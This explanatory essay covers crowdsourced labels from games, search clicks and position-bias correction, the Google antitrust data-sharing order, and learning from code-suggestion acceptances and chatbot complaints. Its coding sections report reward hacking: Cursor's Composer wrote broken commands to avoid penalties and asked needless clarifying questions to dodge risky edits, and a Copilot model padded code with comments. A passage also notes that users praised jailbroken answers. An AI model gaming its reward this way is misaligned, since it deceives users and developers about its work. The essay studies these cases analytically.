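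To see how predictable the labels were, Robertson and colleagues built a program that played the game without using the picture at all. It read only the off-limits words and estimated which word would come next. Leaving out a constant, the estimate for a word t is

P(t is next) ∝ P(t) × P(first off-limits word | t) × P(second off-limits word | t) × …

The first term is the share of all labels that are t. Each of the others is how often that off-limits word was already on a picture when players added t. Suppose the off-limits words are "car" and "suv". If "truck" makes up 0.5% of all labels, and "car" came before it on 30% of the pictures labeled "truck" and "suv" on 5%, its score is 0.005 × 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.000075. "Black" makes up 3.3% of labels, but if "car" came before it on only 3% of the pictures labeled "black" and "suv" on 0.2%, its score is about 0.000002, so the program tries "truck"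 first. The real model also mixed in each word's overall frequency, so that a combination it had never seen did not get a score of zero.

The program played 205 games against human partners and matched them on 69% of all pictures, and on 81% of those that had at least one off-limits word. In one game it saw the off-limits words "car" and "suv", tried "wheels" and "vehicle", and then matched its partner on "truck". The words it matched were usually the second or third that the human typed, so it was not relying on strange guesses late in the round.

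The program depended on earlier players, though. The two percentages imply that it matched on only about one in ten of the pictures with no taboo words. The first label on a picture still had to come from someone who had looked at it. The program guessed later labels almost entirely from the taboo words, which the designers had added to get more specific labels.

A correct label can carry very little information. Robertson and colleagues measured this information in bits. A label to which their model gives probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a label with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 carries 10. The first label on a picture averaged 9.2 bits, the second 8.5 and the fifth 7.5. If the labels had been independent, every position would have averaged about 9.3.

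The first word that a person typed for a picture averaged 8.7 bits of information, while words from the fifth onward were more unusual and averaged 11.7. But the game moved to the next picture at the first match, and von Ahn and Dabbish had used only the matched words, so the later words rarely became labels.

General labels are more useful for some purposes than others. Von Ahn and Dabbish argued that a blind person using a screen reader is better off knowing that a picture contains a man than knowing nothing. For image search, Robertson and colleagues doubted the value of one more picture labeled "car" when Microsoft's search engine already returned 150 million results for the word. They thought "red bmw" would be more useful. Specific labels would also be more useful for training a model to recognize cars, because general ones were already plentiful.

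Google had tried to fix the problem by giving between 50 and 150 points for a match, depending on how specific the word was, but the incentive was too weak. The program chose the same first word 95% of the time whether it played to maximize points or matches.

Robertson and colleagues suggested awarding points in proportion to the information a label added, in bits, so that "red" would earn little on a picture already labeled "sunset" and "sky" but more on one labeled "face" and "nose". They also suggested delaying matches on common words, so that "frigate bird" could match at once but "black" only after ten seconds. A third option they considered was to hide the off-limits words and give no points for matching on one. They had not yet tested any of these ideas with players, and making matches harder might have made the game less fun.

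Other games checked their labels differently. In Verbosity, also from von Ahn's group, one player sees a secret word such as "milk" and gives clues such as "it is white", and the partner guesses the word. In TagATune, a music game by Edith Law, two players each hear a clip, describe it to each other, and decide whether the clips are the same. Both designs should discourage obvious answers, because "it is a thing" does not help anyone guess "milk", and "music" fits both clips whether or not they are the same.

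### Drawings and street scans

Players of the ESP Game label pictures, whereas players of Quick, Draw!, which Google released in 2016, draw pictures to match labels. The game names an object, the player has 20 seconds to sketch it, and a neural network calls out guesses. The site openly invites players to help teach the network by adding their drawings to a public dataset. But no second player has to confirm that a drawing matches its label, so a scribble made in response to "cat" goes into the dataset under "cat", along with a note of whether the network recognized it.

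Pokémon Go, a 2016 phone game, sends players around their neighborhoods to catch imaginary creatures. Players collect items at PokéStops, which are real places such as statues and murals. Niantic, the game's developer, used the heading "Help us map the world in AR" to announce a feature for filming these places. AR is augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to a camera's view of the world. Engadget's *'Pokémon Go' gets AR Mapping tasks to enable more realistic effects* (2020) dated the announcement to May 2020 and explained that players would benefit because creatures could hide behind a real tree.

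Scanning was optional, and Niantic told players a fair amount about it. A Niantic help page listed what a scan recorded: a stream of images, the time and place, the phone's movements and some device details. Niantic said it would use these to build 3D maps, help devices understand their surroundings and offer new AR experiences. Its *Are scans of PokéStops or Gyms used to determine if they are still valid* added that the company would obscure faces and license plates. In October 2020, Niantic opened scanning tasks to players at level 20 and above, but not to children's accounts, according to its *AR Mapping tasks are coming to Pokémon GO* (2020).

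A scan needs no typed label, because the camera's position is the label. Software tracks the same points across many overlapping images and works out both the shape of the place and the phone's position for each shot. A neural network can then learn to predict the position from an image. *Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence* (Brachmann and Prisacariu, 2024) describes a Niantic positioning system built on 10 million scanned locations, with about a million new scans arriving each week. The system could place a phone to within centimeters from a single photograph. Niantic planned to combine what the system had learned about individual places into one large model, with possible uses in games, robotics and autonomous systems.

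After the announcement, many players felt they had been working without knowing it. Carter (2024), in *Niantic's new AI model may have been built by unaware Pokémon Go players*, reported that Niantic had confirmed the system used scans from players who opted in. Niantic also added a note to its post saying that merely walking around and playing did not train an AI model. If that is right, the company rewarded players for a separate mapping task inside the game rather than turning ordinary play into labels, which makes Pokémon Go closer to the ESP Game than popular accounts suggest.

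The use of the scans then changed. In 2025 Niantic sold its games to Scopely, a Saudi-owned company, and moved its mapping work into a new company, Niantic Spatial. *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that's now training robots* (Gioino, 2026) reports that by March 2026 about 1,000 delivery robots run by Coco Robotics were using Niantic Spatial's positioning system in cities where tall buildings interfere with GPS. Niantic Spatial told Gioino that it had built its first system from game scans but that "no single source defines the model", and that it increasingly learned from business customers' data. Its technology chief, Brian McClendon, nevertheless called the player data very high-quality training data, which helped the company use poorer images from elsewhere.

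In June 2026 the Dutch newspaper Trouw linked the scans to military drones and reported that players had contributed unknowingly, according to NL Times' *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players* (2026). The link is Vantor, which makes navigation software for drones, including military ones, and became Niantic Spatial's partner in December 2025. The two companies aimed to let drones find their position when an enemy jams GPS.

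*Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones* (Taylor, 2026) reports that, according to both companies, Vantor had not received any scans from the game, but the scans had trained Niantic's foundation models, the large general models on which Niantic builds other products. A model's parameters keep the effects of its training data, so Vantor could benefit from scans it never saw if its software uses one of those models. It is still unknown whether the software does. *Have Pokémon Go players been unwittingly helping military drones find their targets* (Android Authority, 2026) found nothing that directly tied Vantor's work to training data from players, and both companies described the partnership as at an early stage.

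Niantic Spatial replied that players had opted in and submitted their scans voluntarily under the terms then in force. It also told Android Authority that Pokémon Go no longer shares data with it, and that scanning had ended as part of the game's move to Scopely. These statements do not contradict Trouw's complaint, because someone who filmed a statue in 2021 had agreed to help make a 3D map for AR and would have had little reason to think of drones.

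### Fun, points and access

Because people could not skip it, reCAPTCHA collected a few seconds of work at a time from a very large and varied public. A game attracts only people who enjoy it, but they keep playing. ESP players spent an average of 91 minutes each on the game in total, about as long as it takes to solve 420 reCAPTCHA puzzles, and more than 80% of the early players came back on another day.

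The game gave players a rank based on their total score, and many people apparently kept playing until they reached a new rank. By 2008, 42% of players had scores within 5,000 points of a rank boundary, although scores that close to a boundary made up less than 2% of the possible range.

Keen players also do a disproportionate share of the labeling. In the ESP Game's first four months, 33 people, about 0.2% of all players, played more than 1,000 games each. At the average labeling rate, players needed roughly 260,000 individual plays to produce the whole collection, counting two per game, so these 33 people did at least an eighth of the playing. Their habits and vocabulary would have influenced the labels far more than any one visitor influenced reCAPTCHA's, although each still had to match a randomly chosen partner.

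Games have to be fun, which limits the labeling work they can include. The ESP Game removed a picture from play once pairs kept passing on it, even if not everything in it had been labeled. A CAPTCHA doesn't have to be fun, so it can include duller work.

The reward also affects how much effort people put into each answer. An ESP player who types nonsense scores nothing, while a reCAPTCHA visitor who spots the control word can type nonsense for the other one and still pass. In Pokémon Go, players could improve a PokéStop by scanning it, and Niantic required five scans for the first level, 10 for the second and 25 for the third. It asked players to keep the subject in the frame and walk slowly around it, but those who cared only about the next level had more reason to send many scans than to send good ones.

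## Clicks, purchases and accepted suggestions as labels

CAPTCHAs and labeling games contain explicit questions, but Google has also treated an ordinary page of search results as a question. In internal slides that became evidence in the US antitrust case against the company, Google staff wrote that its basic business was answering questions, but that to learn from users it had to "quietly turn the tables". They described the ten blue links as an implicit question, "Which result is best?", with the titles and previews as background and the user's click as the answer.

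In other slides from the trial exhibits, Google (2023) gave its employees the reason: "We do not understand documents. We fake it." Beyond some basic checks, Google hardly looked at documents. It watched how people reacted to them and took a positive reaction to mean that a document was good, though it admitted that this was a gross simplification. Each searcher benefited from earlier searchers' reactions and added reactions that would help later ones. Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* quotes a further passage, in which Google urged designers to build pages that let it learn from users and "sustain the illusion that we understand".

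### Guesses about a judgment

All of this is implicit feedback, and the behavior behind each label can have other explanations.

| What the person does | Label the company infers | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks a search result | Relevant | It was at the top, or its title was misleading |
| Watches a video to the end | Liked | The viewer fell asleep |
| Buys a product after seeing an ad | The ad was useful | The buyer had already decided |
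| Accepts a suggested line of code | Good | It looked right, or was quick to fix |

A searcher clicks before reading the page, so a click shows at most that the title and preview looked promising. Google therefore also records how long people hover over a link, and whether and how quickly they come back from a page. These records are also ambiguous, because someone who returns after five seconds may have found the page useless or may have found the phone number they wanted.

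A purchase is better evidence of what somebody wanted than a click is, because it costs money. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its remedies ruling in the Google case, described how Google joins ad clicks to "conversion data" from advertisers to work out whether an ad had value. This data covers purchases and time spent on a web page, and can include information from loyalty programs and about visits to physical stores. It can't show whether the ad caused the purchase or whether the buyer later regretted it.

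If people made these mistakes in random directions, a company with billions of clicks could mostly average them out. It can't average out systematic errors, which many people make in the same direction. The checks that protect CAPTCHAs and games don't help either. Google can't use a control item, because it doesn't know in advance which page a searcher needs. An agreement check would do harm, because it would treat a result as relevant even if ten thousand strangers clicked it only because it was listed first.

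### Position bias

People click results near the top of a list more often than lower ones, even when the lower ones are better. Researchers call this position bias. A search engine that ranks results by raw clicks reinforces the bias, because results already at the top get more clicks and so stay there.

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, tracked people's eyes as they chose among search results and compared their clicks with manual relevance judgments. They concluded that clicks were "informative but biased". Clicks were hard to interpret as absolute judgments of a page's relevance, but they were reasonably accurate on average as evidence of which of two results was more relevant.

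If someone skips the first two search results and clicks the third, the third probably looked better than the two above it, though the page may still be no good. The click gives little information about the fourth result, which the person may never have reached. In a longer version of the study, Joachims (2007) found that such comparisons also held between results from different searches, when a person had reworded a query several times. But they can only favor a lower result over a higher one that the person skipped, so they never confirm that the existing order was right.

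Later researchers tried to recover the relevance of each result by modeling what people look at. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) sets out the model that Joachims and others had introduced a few years earlier:

P(click) = P(the item was looked at) × P(it is relevant)

An item's click rate is the chance that a user looks at it, which depends on its position, multiplied by the chance that a user who looks will click, which depends on the item itself. Dividing the click rate by the first chance should therefore give the second.

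| | Top result | Lower result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of showings with a click | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Chance of being looked at | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Estimated relevance | 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5 | 0.12 / 0.2 = 0.6 |

The lower result is better, although it got only a little more than a quarter as many clicks as the higher one. In 100 showings, 88 people did not click it, but 80 of them never looked at it and only eight saw it and passed it by. A naive system would count all 88 against the result.

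In training, a developer applies the same correction to each click, weighting it by one divided by the chance that the user saw the result. A click on the top result counts as about 1.1 clicks, and a click on the lower one counts as five. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) built these weights into a standard ranking algorithm. Because each click has its own weight, the method works even for queries that only one person ever types. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) explains that, in principle, a model trained this way ends up the same as if it had been trained on true relevance labels.

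Search engines can't observe where people look, so they have to estimate how likely people are to look at each position on the page. One way is to swap two results for a random share of visitors. If visitors click the same result 45% of the time in the top position and 10% of the time in the lower one, people must look at the top position 4.5 times as often, because the result's relevance hasn't changed. The swap gives some visitors a worse page.

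Large weights also magnify random error. After 100 showings, the estimate of 0.6 for the lower result has a standard error of about 0.16, against about 0.06 for the top result, so a lead of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. After 10,000 showings, the lower result's standard error falls below 0.02, and the same lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. Google can collect 10,000 showings of a popular query quickly, but a small search engine may never collect that many.

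The correction divides each click by the chance that the item was viewed, so it fails for anything the system never displayed, where that chance is zero. This is the selection bias in the 2020 paper's title, which arises because people can only click what somebody has chosen to show them.

It also assumes that people click only relevant results, but many people trust the search engine and click its first result even when it is poor. If a quarter of those who look at an irrelevant top result click it anyway, the click rate is 0.9 × (r + 0.25 × (1 − r)), where r is the true relevance. A click rate of 0.45 then gives an r of only 0.33. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proves that dividing by the viewing chance cannot, in general, remove this trust bias. It proposes subtracting the clicks that come from trust alone before dividing. In the example, that means subtracting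 0.225 and dividing the remainder by 0.675.

*Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) shows that such corrections can guarantee a correct answer only when the chance of a click is a linear function of relevance, as it is in both examples here. Real people may well behave in more complicated ways, and collecting more clicks doesn't help because the limit is mathematical. A company that learns from clicks still has to assume a pattern of behavior and accept some error if the assumption is wrong.

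Even a perfect correction estimates only how often people would click a result if they looked at it, so a page with an enticing title and no useful content would still score well.

A system can learn from old clicks after correcting them for bias, or it can change what people see and learn from their reactions. *To Model or to Intervene* compared the two approaches. Correcting old clicks worked best when they had little bias or noise, but could otherwise make the results worse for users. Learning from live changes was more robust, but requires control over what people see.

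### What search clicks are worth

The antitrust case made Google and its rivals testify about the value of clicks. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search through exclusive deals that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Those deals also gave it far more queries and clicks than any competitor. In his September 2025 ruling on remedies, Mehta called user-interaction data the "raw material" for improving Google's search services.

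Google logs each query in a system called Glue, along with the results it displayed, what the user clicked or hovered over, and how long they stayed. One component, Navboost, which a witness described as "just a giant table", adds up people's clicks on web results. Google trains Navboost on 13 months of data from users worldwide, an amount Bing would need more than 17 years to receive.

Google's newer ranking models need fewer clicks. One of them, RankEmbed, trains on one hundredth of the data that earlier models used and gives better results. It learns from scores that human raters give to search results and from a portion of 70 days of search logs, though the court redacted the size of that portion. Google's vice president of search testified that a later version particularly helped with rare queries, where understanding language matters more. The claim that Google hardly understands documents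 probably no longer holds.

Clicks play a much smaller role in training language models. Google considered pre-training its Gemini models on search data and decided that the benefits didn't justify it. It does use some "Search data" to train the model that writes AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the results, but the plaintiffs never established what kind or how much. Mehta declined to order Google to share that data.

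Gabriel Weinberg of DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, testified that access to Google's clicks would probably speed up DuckDuckGo's work by years. Google's rivals had an obvious interest in calling the clicks valuable, but Google's own objection supports their claim. The company argued that rivals could use the data to train a language model that mimicked its rankings, although its expert witness conceded that he was not claiming they could match Google's quality.

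Mehta ordered Google to give qualified competitors the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed at least twice, with a cap on the number of releases. Google doesn't have to hand over the models or the raters' scores. Some detail must also be removed from the data first, because a search about a rare illness from a small town can identify the person who typed it. One protection, k-anonymity, releases a record only if enough other records look the same. Google's privacy filters removed 99% of queries from a similar disclosure in Europe. Filters of this kind remove rare queries first, and rivals expect those queries to help them most. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research group, warned that the pared-down order might be ineffectual.

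Mehta entered the final judgment in December 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) required companies that receive the data to show every year that they still meet security standards and plan to compete. Google appealed the next month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) described the ruling as imposing only modest limits.

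In May 2026 Mehta refused to suspend the data-sharing order during the appeal, partly because any transfer was likely to be some way off, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Judge Keeps Heat on Google Over Search Data Sharing* (2026). The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing by October 21, when the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). Both sides jointly asked for a date as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

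### Accepted and rejected code

Programmers produce a similar signal when they accept or ignore an AI tool's suggestion for completing their code. They can judge better than searchers because they can read the whole suggestion first. There is also little position bias, since the tool usually shows one suggestion at a time. But a programmer in a hurry can accept code that merely looks right.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains directly on these decisions. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the training with a simple reward. The model earns 0.75 points for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward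 for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 points on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does best by withholding the second. The reward that Cursor really uses is more complicated, and also takes the size of the suggestion into account.

Training then follows a rule called the policy gradient:

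change in parameters ∝ average of (reward × the change that makes the suggestion more likely)

When a user accepts a suggestion, Cursor's model becomes more likely to make it in similar code, and a rejection makes it less likely, but only a third as strongly. This training rule only works on suggestions from the model's current version, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions to users. Releasing one and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Programmers using Cursor are therefore taking part in a continuous experiment. *To Model or to Intervene* compared this live approach with correcting old clicks.

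The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives about 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. That is a real benefit, but readers who see only the 28% figure could easily conclude that the model had become much better at writing code.

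The same arithmetic applies to GitHub's Copilot, a rival tool. GitHub reported that the November release of its next-edit model displayed 24.5% fewer suggestions than the version before it, with a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about 4% fewer suggestions in total. They also hid suggestions less often, so the release was probably an improvement. But the acceptance rate alone can't show whether a model has become better at choosing what to suggest or just more cautious.

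Unlike Cursor, GitHub used ordinary users' acceptances to decide which version of this model to release. It first trained the model on pull requests, which are finished changes that programmers submit for review, but the resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company and found that a smaller, carefully chosen set worked better than a larger one. In later training, another AI model graded the suggestions.

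### When the model learns to please the measure

GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for Copilot's suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing heavily on this rate could favor large volumes of short, simple suggestions. Programmers rarely reject a suggestion as simple as a closing bracket. GitHub began to also count the characters that programmers accepted and kept, and its newer model raised that figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

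During development, however, an early version that GitHub trained by reinforcement learning wrote longer completions and padded them with comments, which don't affect what a program does. GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments. It doesn't report which part of the reward had encouraged them.

Cursor extended its method from single suggestions to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' sessions, turns their responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. In a live comparison, Composer's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in the project, and users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up. These gains are small, but they are more convincing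 than a rise in acceptance, because they are measured after the programmer has had some time to find faults.

Composer also learned to avoid bad scores by writing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which Composer wrote a tool command incorrectly, such as a command to read a file, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.

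The second trick was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. A good programmer also asks questions when a request is unclear, so no single conversation would have looked suspicious. Cursor noticed the problem because the share of responses containing edits kept dropping, and it then changed the reward.

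Cursor's researchers argue that cheating is harder to get away with here than in simulated training, because real users complain when they don't get what they need, and those complaints help the company find and fix the problem. This seems right for failures that users notice. But a programmer who accepts a working function with a hidden security flaw sends the same signal as one who accepts a sound function, and neither monitoring nor complaints will reveal the difference until somebody finds the flaw. In both of Cursor's cases, the fault was in how the company converted behavior into a reward, and the researchers could correct it once they knew about it.

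Cursor expects user feedback to change as the models take on longer tasks. Users now respond to an edit within an hour. If the model works in the background for several hours, they will respond less often but will judge a finished result, which Cursor thinks will make the feedback clearer. Each response will also carry more weight, and a programmer who returns to several hours of unfamiliar code may check only that it runs.

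## Chatbot conversations and ratings as training data

Programmers who use Cursor mostly accept or reject the model's suggestions. People using a general chatbot can also reply, and they often explain what was wrong. One conversation can therefore contain both explicit and implicit feedback.

| What the user does | Training example a developer can make from it |
|---|---|
| Presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The request and the answer, marked good or bad |
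| Asks for another answer to the same request | Both answers, with the one the user kept marked as better |
| Copies the answer | The request and the answer, marked good |
| Repeats the request in different words | The first request and its answer, marked bad |
| Says what was wrong | The old answer marked bad and a corrected one marked good |
| Says thanks | The request and the answer, marked good |
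| Leaves | Usually none |

Most of these user actions rate a single answer, whereas a reward model usually learns from comparisons between two answers to the same request. A training method called KTO works without pairs, making answers marked good more likely and answers marked bad less likely. Leaving the conversation is the hardest action to learn from, because satisfied and disappointed users both leave.

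AI companies confirm some of these uses. According to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), six leading US companies train their models on what users type. That text includes corrections and thanks, but a company can train on it without using them to judge the model's answers. OpenAI has acknowledged using thumbs ratings as a reward in a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in 2025, and Cursor trains on whether users accept its suggestions and on their dissatisfied follow-ups. Arena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots, also records whether they copy or highlight an answer. Its *Privacy Policy* lets it give such data to AI developers, who may use it to improve their products.

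### Turning a complaint into a preference pair

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks "Is water wet?" and wants a yes-or-no answer. The chatbot replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that the answer should have been only YES or NO.

To turn this exchange into preference data, a developer first uses software to recognize the complaint as a correction. A model then writes an answer that addresses the complaint, here just "YES". The developer stores the original request with "YES" as the preferred answer and "YES, water is wet" as the rejected one. If a reward model scores the longer answer one point higher, it predicts only a 27% chance that a person prefers "YES", so training raises the score of "YES" and lowers the score of the longer answer.

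When a user complains about a chatbot's answer, a developer can most easily get a preferred answer for training by taking the chatbot's second attempt from the log. But the user never chose between the two answers, and the second may be no better. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used a reward model to compare chatbots' answers before and after a complaint. In one collection of chats, the second answer scored higher only 58% of the time, even when the reward model's input included the complaint. In another, it scored higher 74% of the time. A developer who always labeled the second answer as better would often be wrong.

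### Mining old conversations for feedback

Liu and colleagues used two public collections of chatbot conversations. LMSYS-chat-1M comes from Arena, where people test chatbots. WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations, and it contains more everyday work than LMSYS-chat-1M.

Researchers read 109 conversations and marked each user message after the first as praise, one of four kinds of negative feedback, or neither. The four kinds were rephrasing the request, saying the answer was wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something missing. Two of the researchers agreed fairly well when they labeled the same conversations.

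In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onward. In LMSYS, the share rose from 43 of 74 second messages to 24 of 25 messages from the fifth onward. Almost all the feedback was negative, though the definition was broad enough to include asking for a label on a chart's axis. The LMSYS conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had found feedback, so its rates are probably higher than those in ordinary chats.

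To search more conversations, the team prompted GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify every message after the first. On the conversations the team had labeled by hand, the model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. More than 80% of these messages contained feedback by the hand count, so flagging every message would have worked better. The model reached 81% accuracy on short excerpts that all contained feedback, but the training data still included its mistakes as well as the users'.

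Praise was also a poor guide to quality. In LMSYS, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to "jailbreak" the chatbot, or get it to ignore its safety rules, and users thanked it for complying. Training that rewarded every praised answer would reward those answers too. In WildChat, by contrast, praise tended to follow clear, demanding requests.

The team therefore concentrated on complaints. For 20,000 conversations at a time, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new answer to the request whose original answer had drawn a complaint. In one version it received only the request, and in the other it also received the old answer and the complaint. The researchers then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to reproduce the new answers.

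They tested the results on MTBench, a set of 80 short two-part questions that people wrote for the benchmark, and on 500 longer, harder requests from WildBench, which draws on real users' chats. GPT-4 graded the answers. Higher scores are better, but the two scales are not comparable.

| Model and source of chats | MTBench, complaint ignored | MTBench, complaint used | WildBench, complaint ignored | WildBench, complaint used |
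|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaint improved results on MTBench in three of the four cases and made no real difference in the fourth, but it hurt results on WildBench every time. The requests that drew complaints were not especially useful for training either, since training on new answers to randomly chosen requests did at least as well on WildBench. Much of the overall gain came from copying a stronger model. Mistral's MTBench score rose from 3.09 to near 6 whichever set of new answers it learned from.

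KTO, which used only the verdicts, did worse in all eight comparisons than training models to copy new answers written without the complaint. With the LMSYS chats, KTO lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes may follow the instructions less closely. They also raise the possibility that targeted examples help only with easier tasks.

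### Learning from the next message

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the follow-up message without classifying it, writing a new answer or training a reward model. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a conversation, the chatbot's answer and the user's next message.
2. Calculate how likely the model is to produce each token of that answer.
3. Put the user's next message into the prompt as a hint about the future, and calculate the same probabilities again.
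4. Make tokens that became more likely with the hint more likely in future, and tokens that became less likely less so.

The size of each change depends on a weight:

weight of a token = log [ P(token, with the next message) / P(token, without it) ]

Both probabilities also depend on the conversation so far and the earlier tokens of the answer. Suppose the word "YES" in "YES, water is wet" has a probability of 0.60 without the complaint and 0.75 with it. Its weight is about +0.22. If the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.50 to 0.05, the comma's weight is about −2.3, so training mostly discourages the model from continuing after "YES". A preference pair would have provided only one judgment of the whole answer.

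The formula also explains why unrelated messages have little effect. In one example from the researchers, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks what 27 × 4 is. The second question barely changes the probabilities the model assigns to the words in the email. If a word's probability moves from 0.40 to 0.39, its weight is −0.025. The team found weights close to zero throughout such answers, with occasional small positive ones, so changing the subject sometimes counts as mild approval.

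The training data came from WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations with signs of dissatisfaction or requests for changes. The researchers dropped about 6,000 that ended after one answer, because these had no next message to learn from. They trained on the other 14,000, which contained about 50,000 answers with a follow-up. They then repeated the experiment with 14,000 random WildChat conversations. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

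| Test | Before training | After selected chats | After random chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general requests, AI judge) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, hard prompts such as math and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

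These gains are modest, and most shrink or disappear with random chats. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts, and two versions of the open model Olmo improved slightly. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-4B to copy the logged answers, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so the improvement came from the follow-ups.

The method adapted much faster to one person's tastes. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time. However, another AI model played the user and judged the answers, and real people are less consistent. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method cannot separate sincere follow-ups from those meant to push the model toward unsafe behavior. The jailbreakers in LMSYS would be a problem for this method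 too.

### Whether models still need users' complaints

A developer might not need users' feedback if one AI model can grade another's answers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this by planting errors in good answers. For 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, math and logic, they had a model make four broken versions of each answer. In one, a database command to delete inactive users became a command to delete every user. The same model wrote simulated complaints that varied in detail.

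That model, Gemini 3 Flash, and the smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to improve the broken answers, with and without a complaint. A separate AI judge, given an explanation of the correct fix, checked whether they had succeeded.

| What the complaint revealed | Gemini 3 Flash fixed | Qwen3-8B fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
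| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling a model that an answer is wrong gives it about as much information as a thumbs-down, but even that helped. Gemini repaired most answers that contained planted errors without any help, and a full explanation led it to fix roughly two-thirds of the rest.

The researchers also asked an AI judge to choose between the revisions made with and without the complaint. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 55% of the time for Gemini's revisions. Yet the same kind of judge could nearly always tell an original answer from its broken copy, where little else differed. Revisions made without a complaint contained more changes to style, and the researchers concluded that these changes misled the judge.

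AI judges were also less accurate on the errors that AI models had trouble fixing. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it was right 88% of the time on problems that it could solve unaided and 72% of the time on those it could solve only with a complaint. Users' feedback is therefore most valuable for the errors that an AI judge is most likely to miss. More capable models may leave fewer such errors, but a developer who relied only on AI judges would have trouble finding those that remained.

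The study also used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Gemini addressed 89% of them when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't, while Qwen addressed 53% and 26%. This evidence is weaker because the test checked whether a revision did what the user had asked, which favors a model that could read the request, and the user might have been wrong. Human reviewers also agreed only slightly with the AI judge's verdicts on these cases, although they agreed well with its verdicts on the planted errors.

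### Why the three studies disagree

Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the disappointing results from Liu's team to the AI judges. This is consistent with an earlier finding that a reward model usually gave higher scores to answers written without the complaint. It explains the training results less well, because the same GPT-4 judge gave higher scores for using complaints on MTBench but lower scores on WildBench. AI judges may be less reliable on WildBench's harder questions, but neither team tested this.

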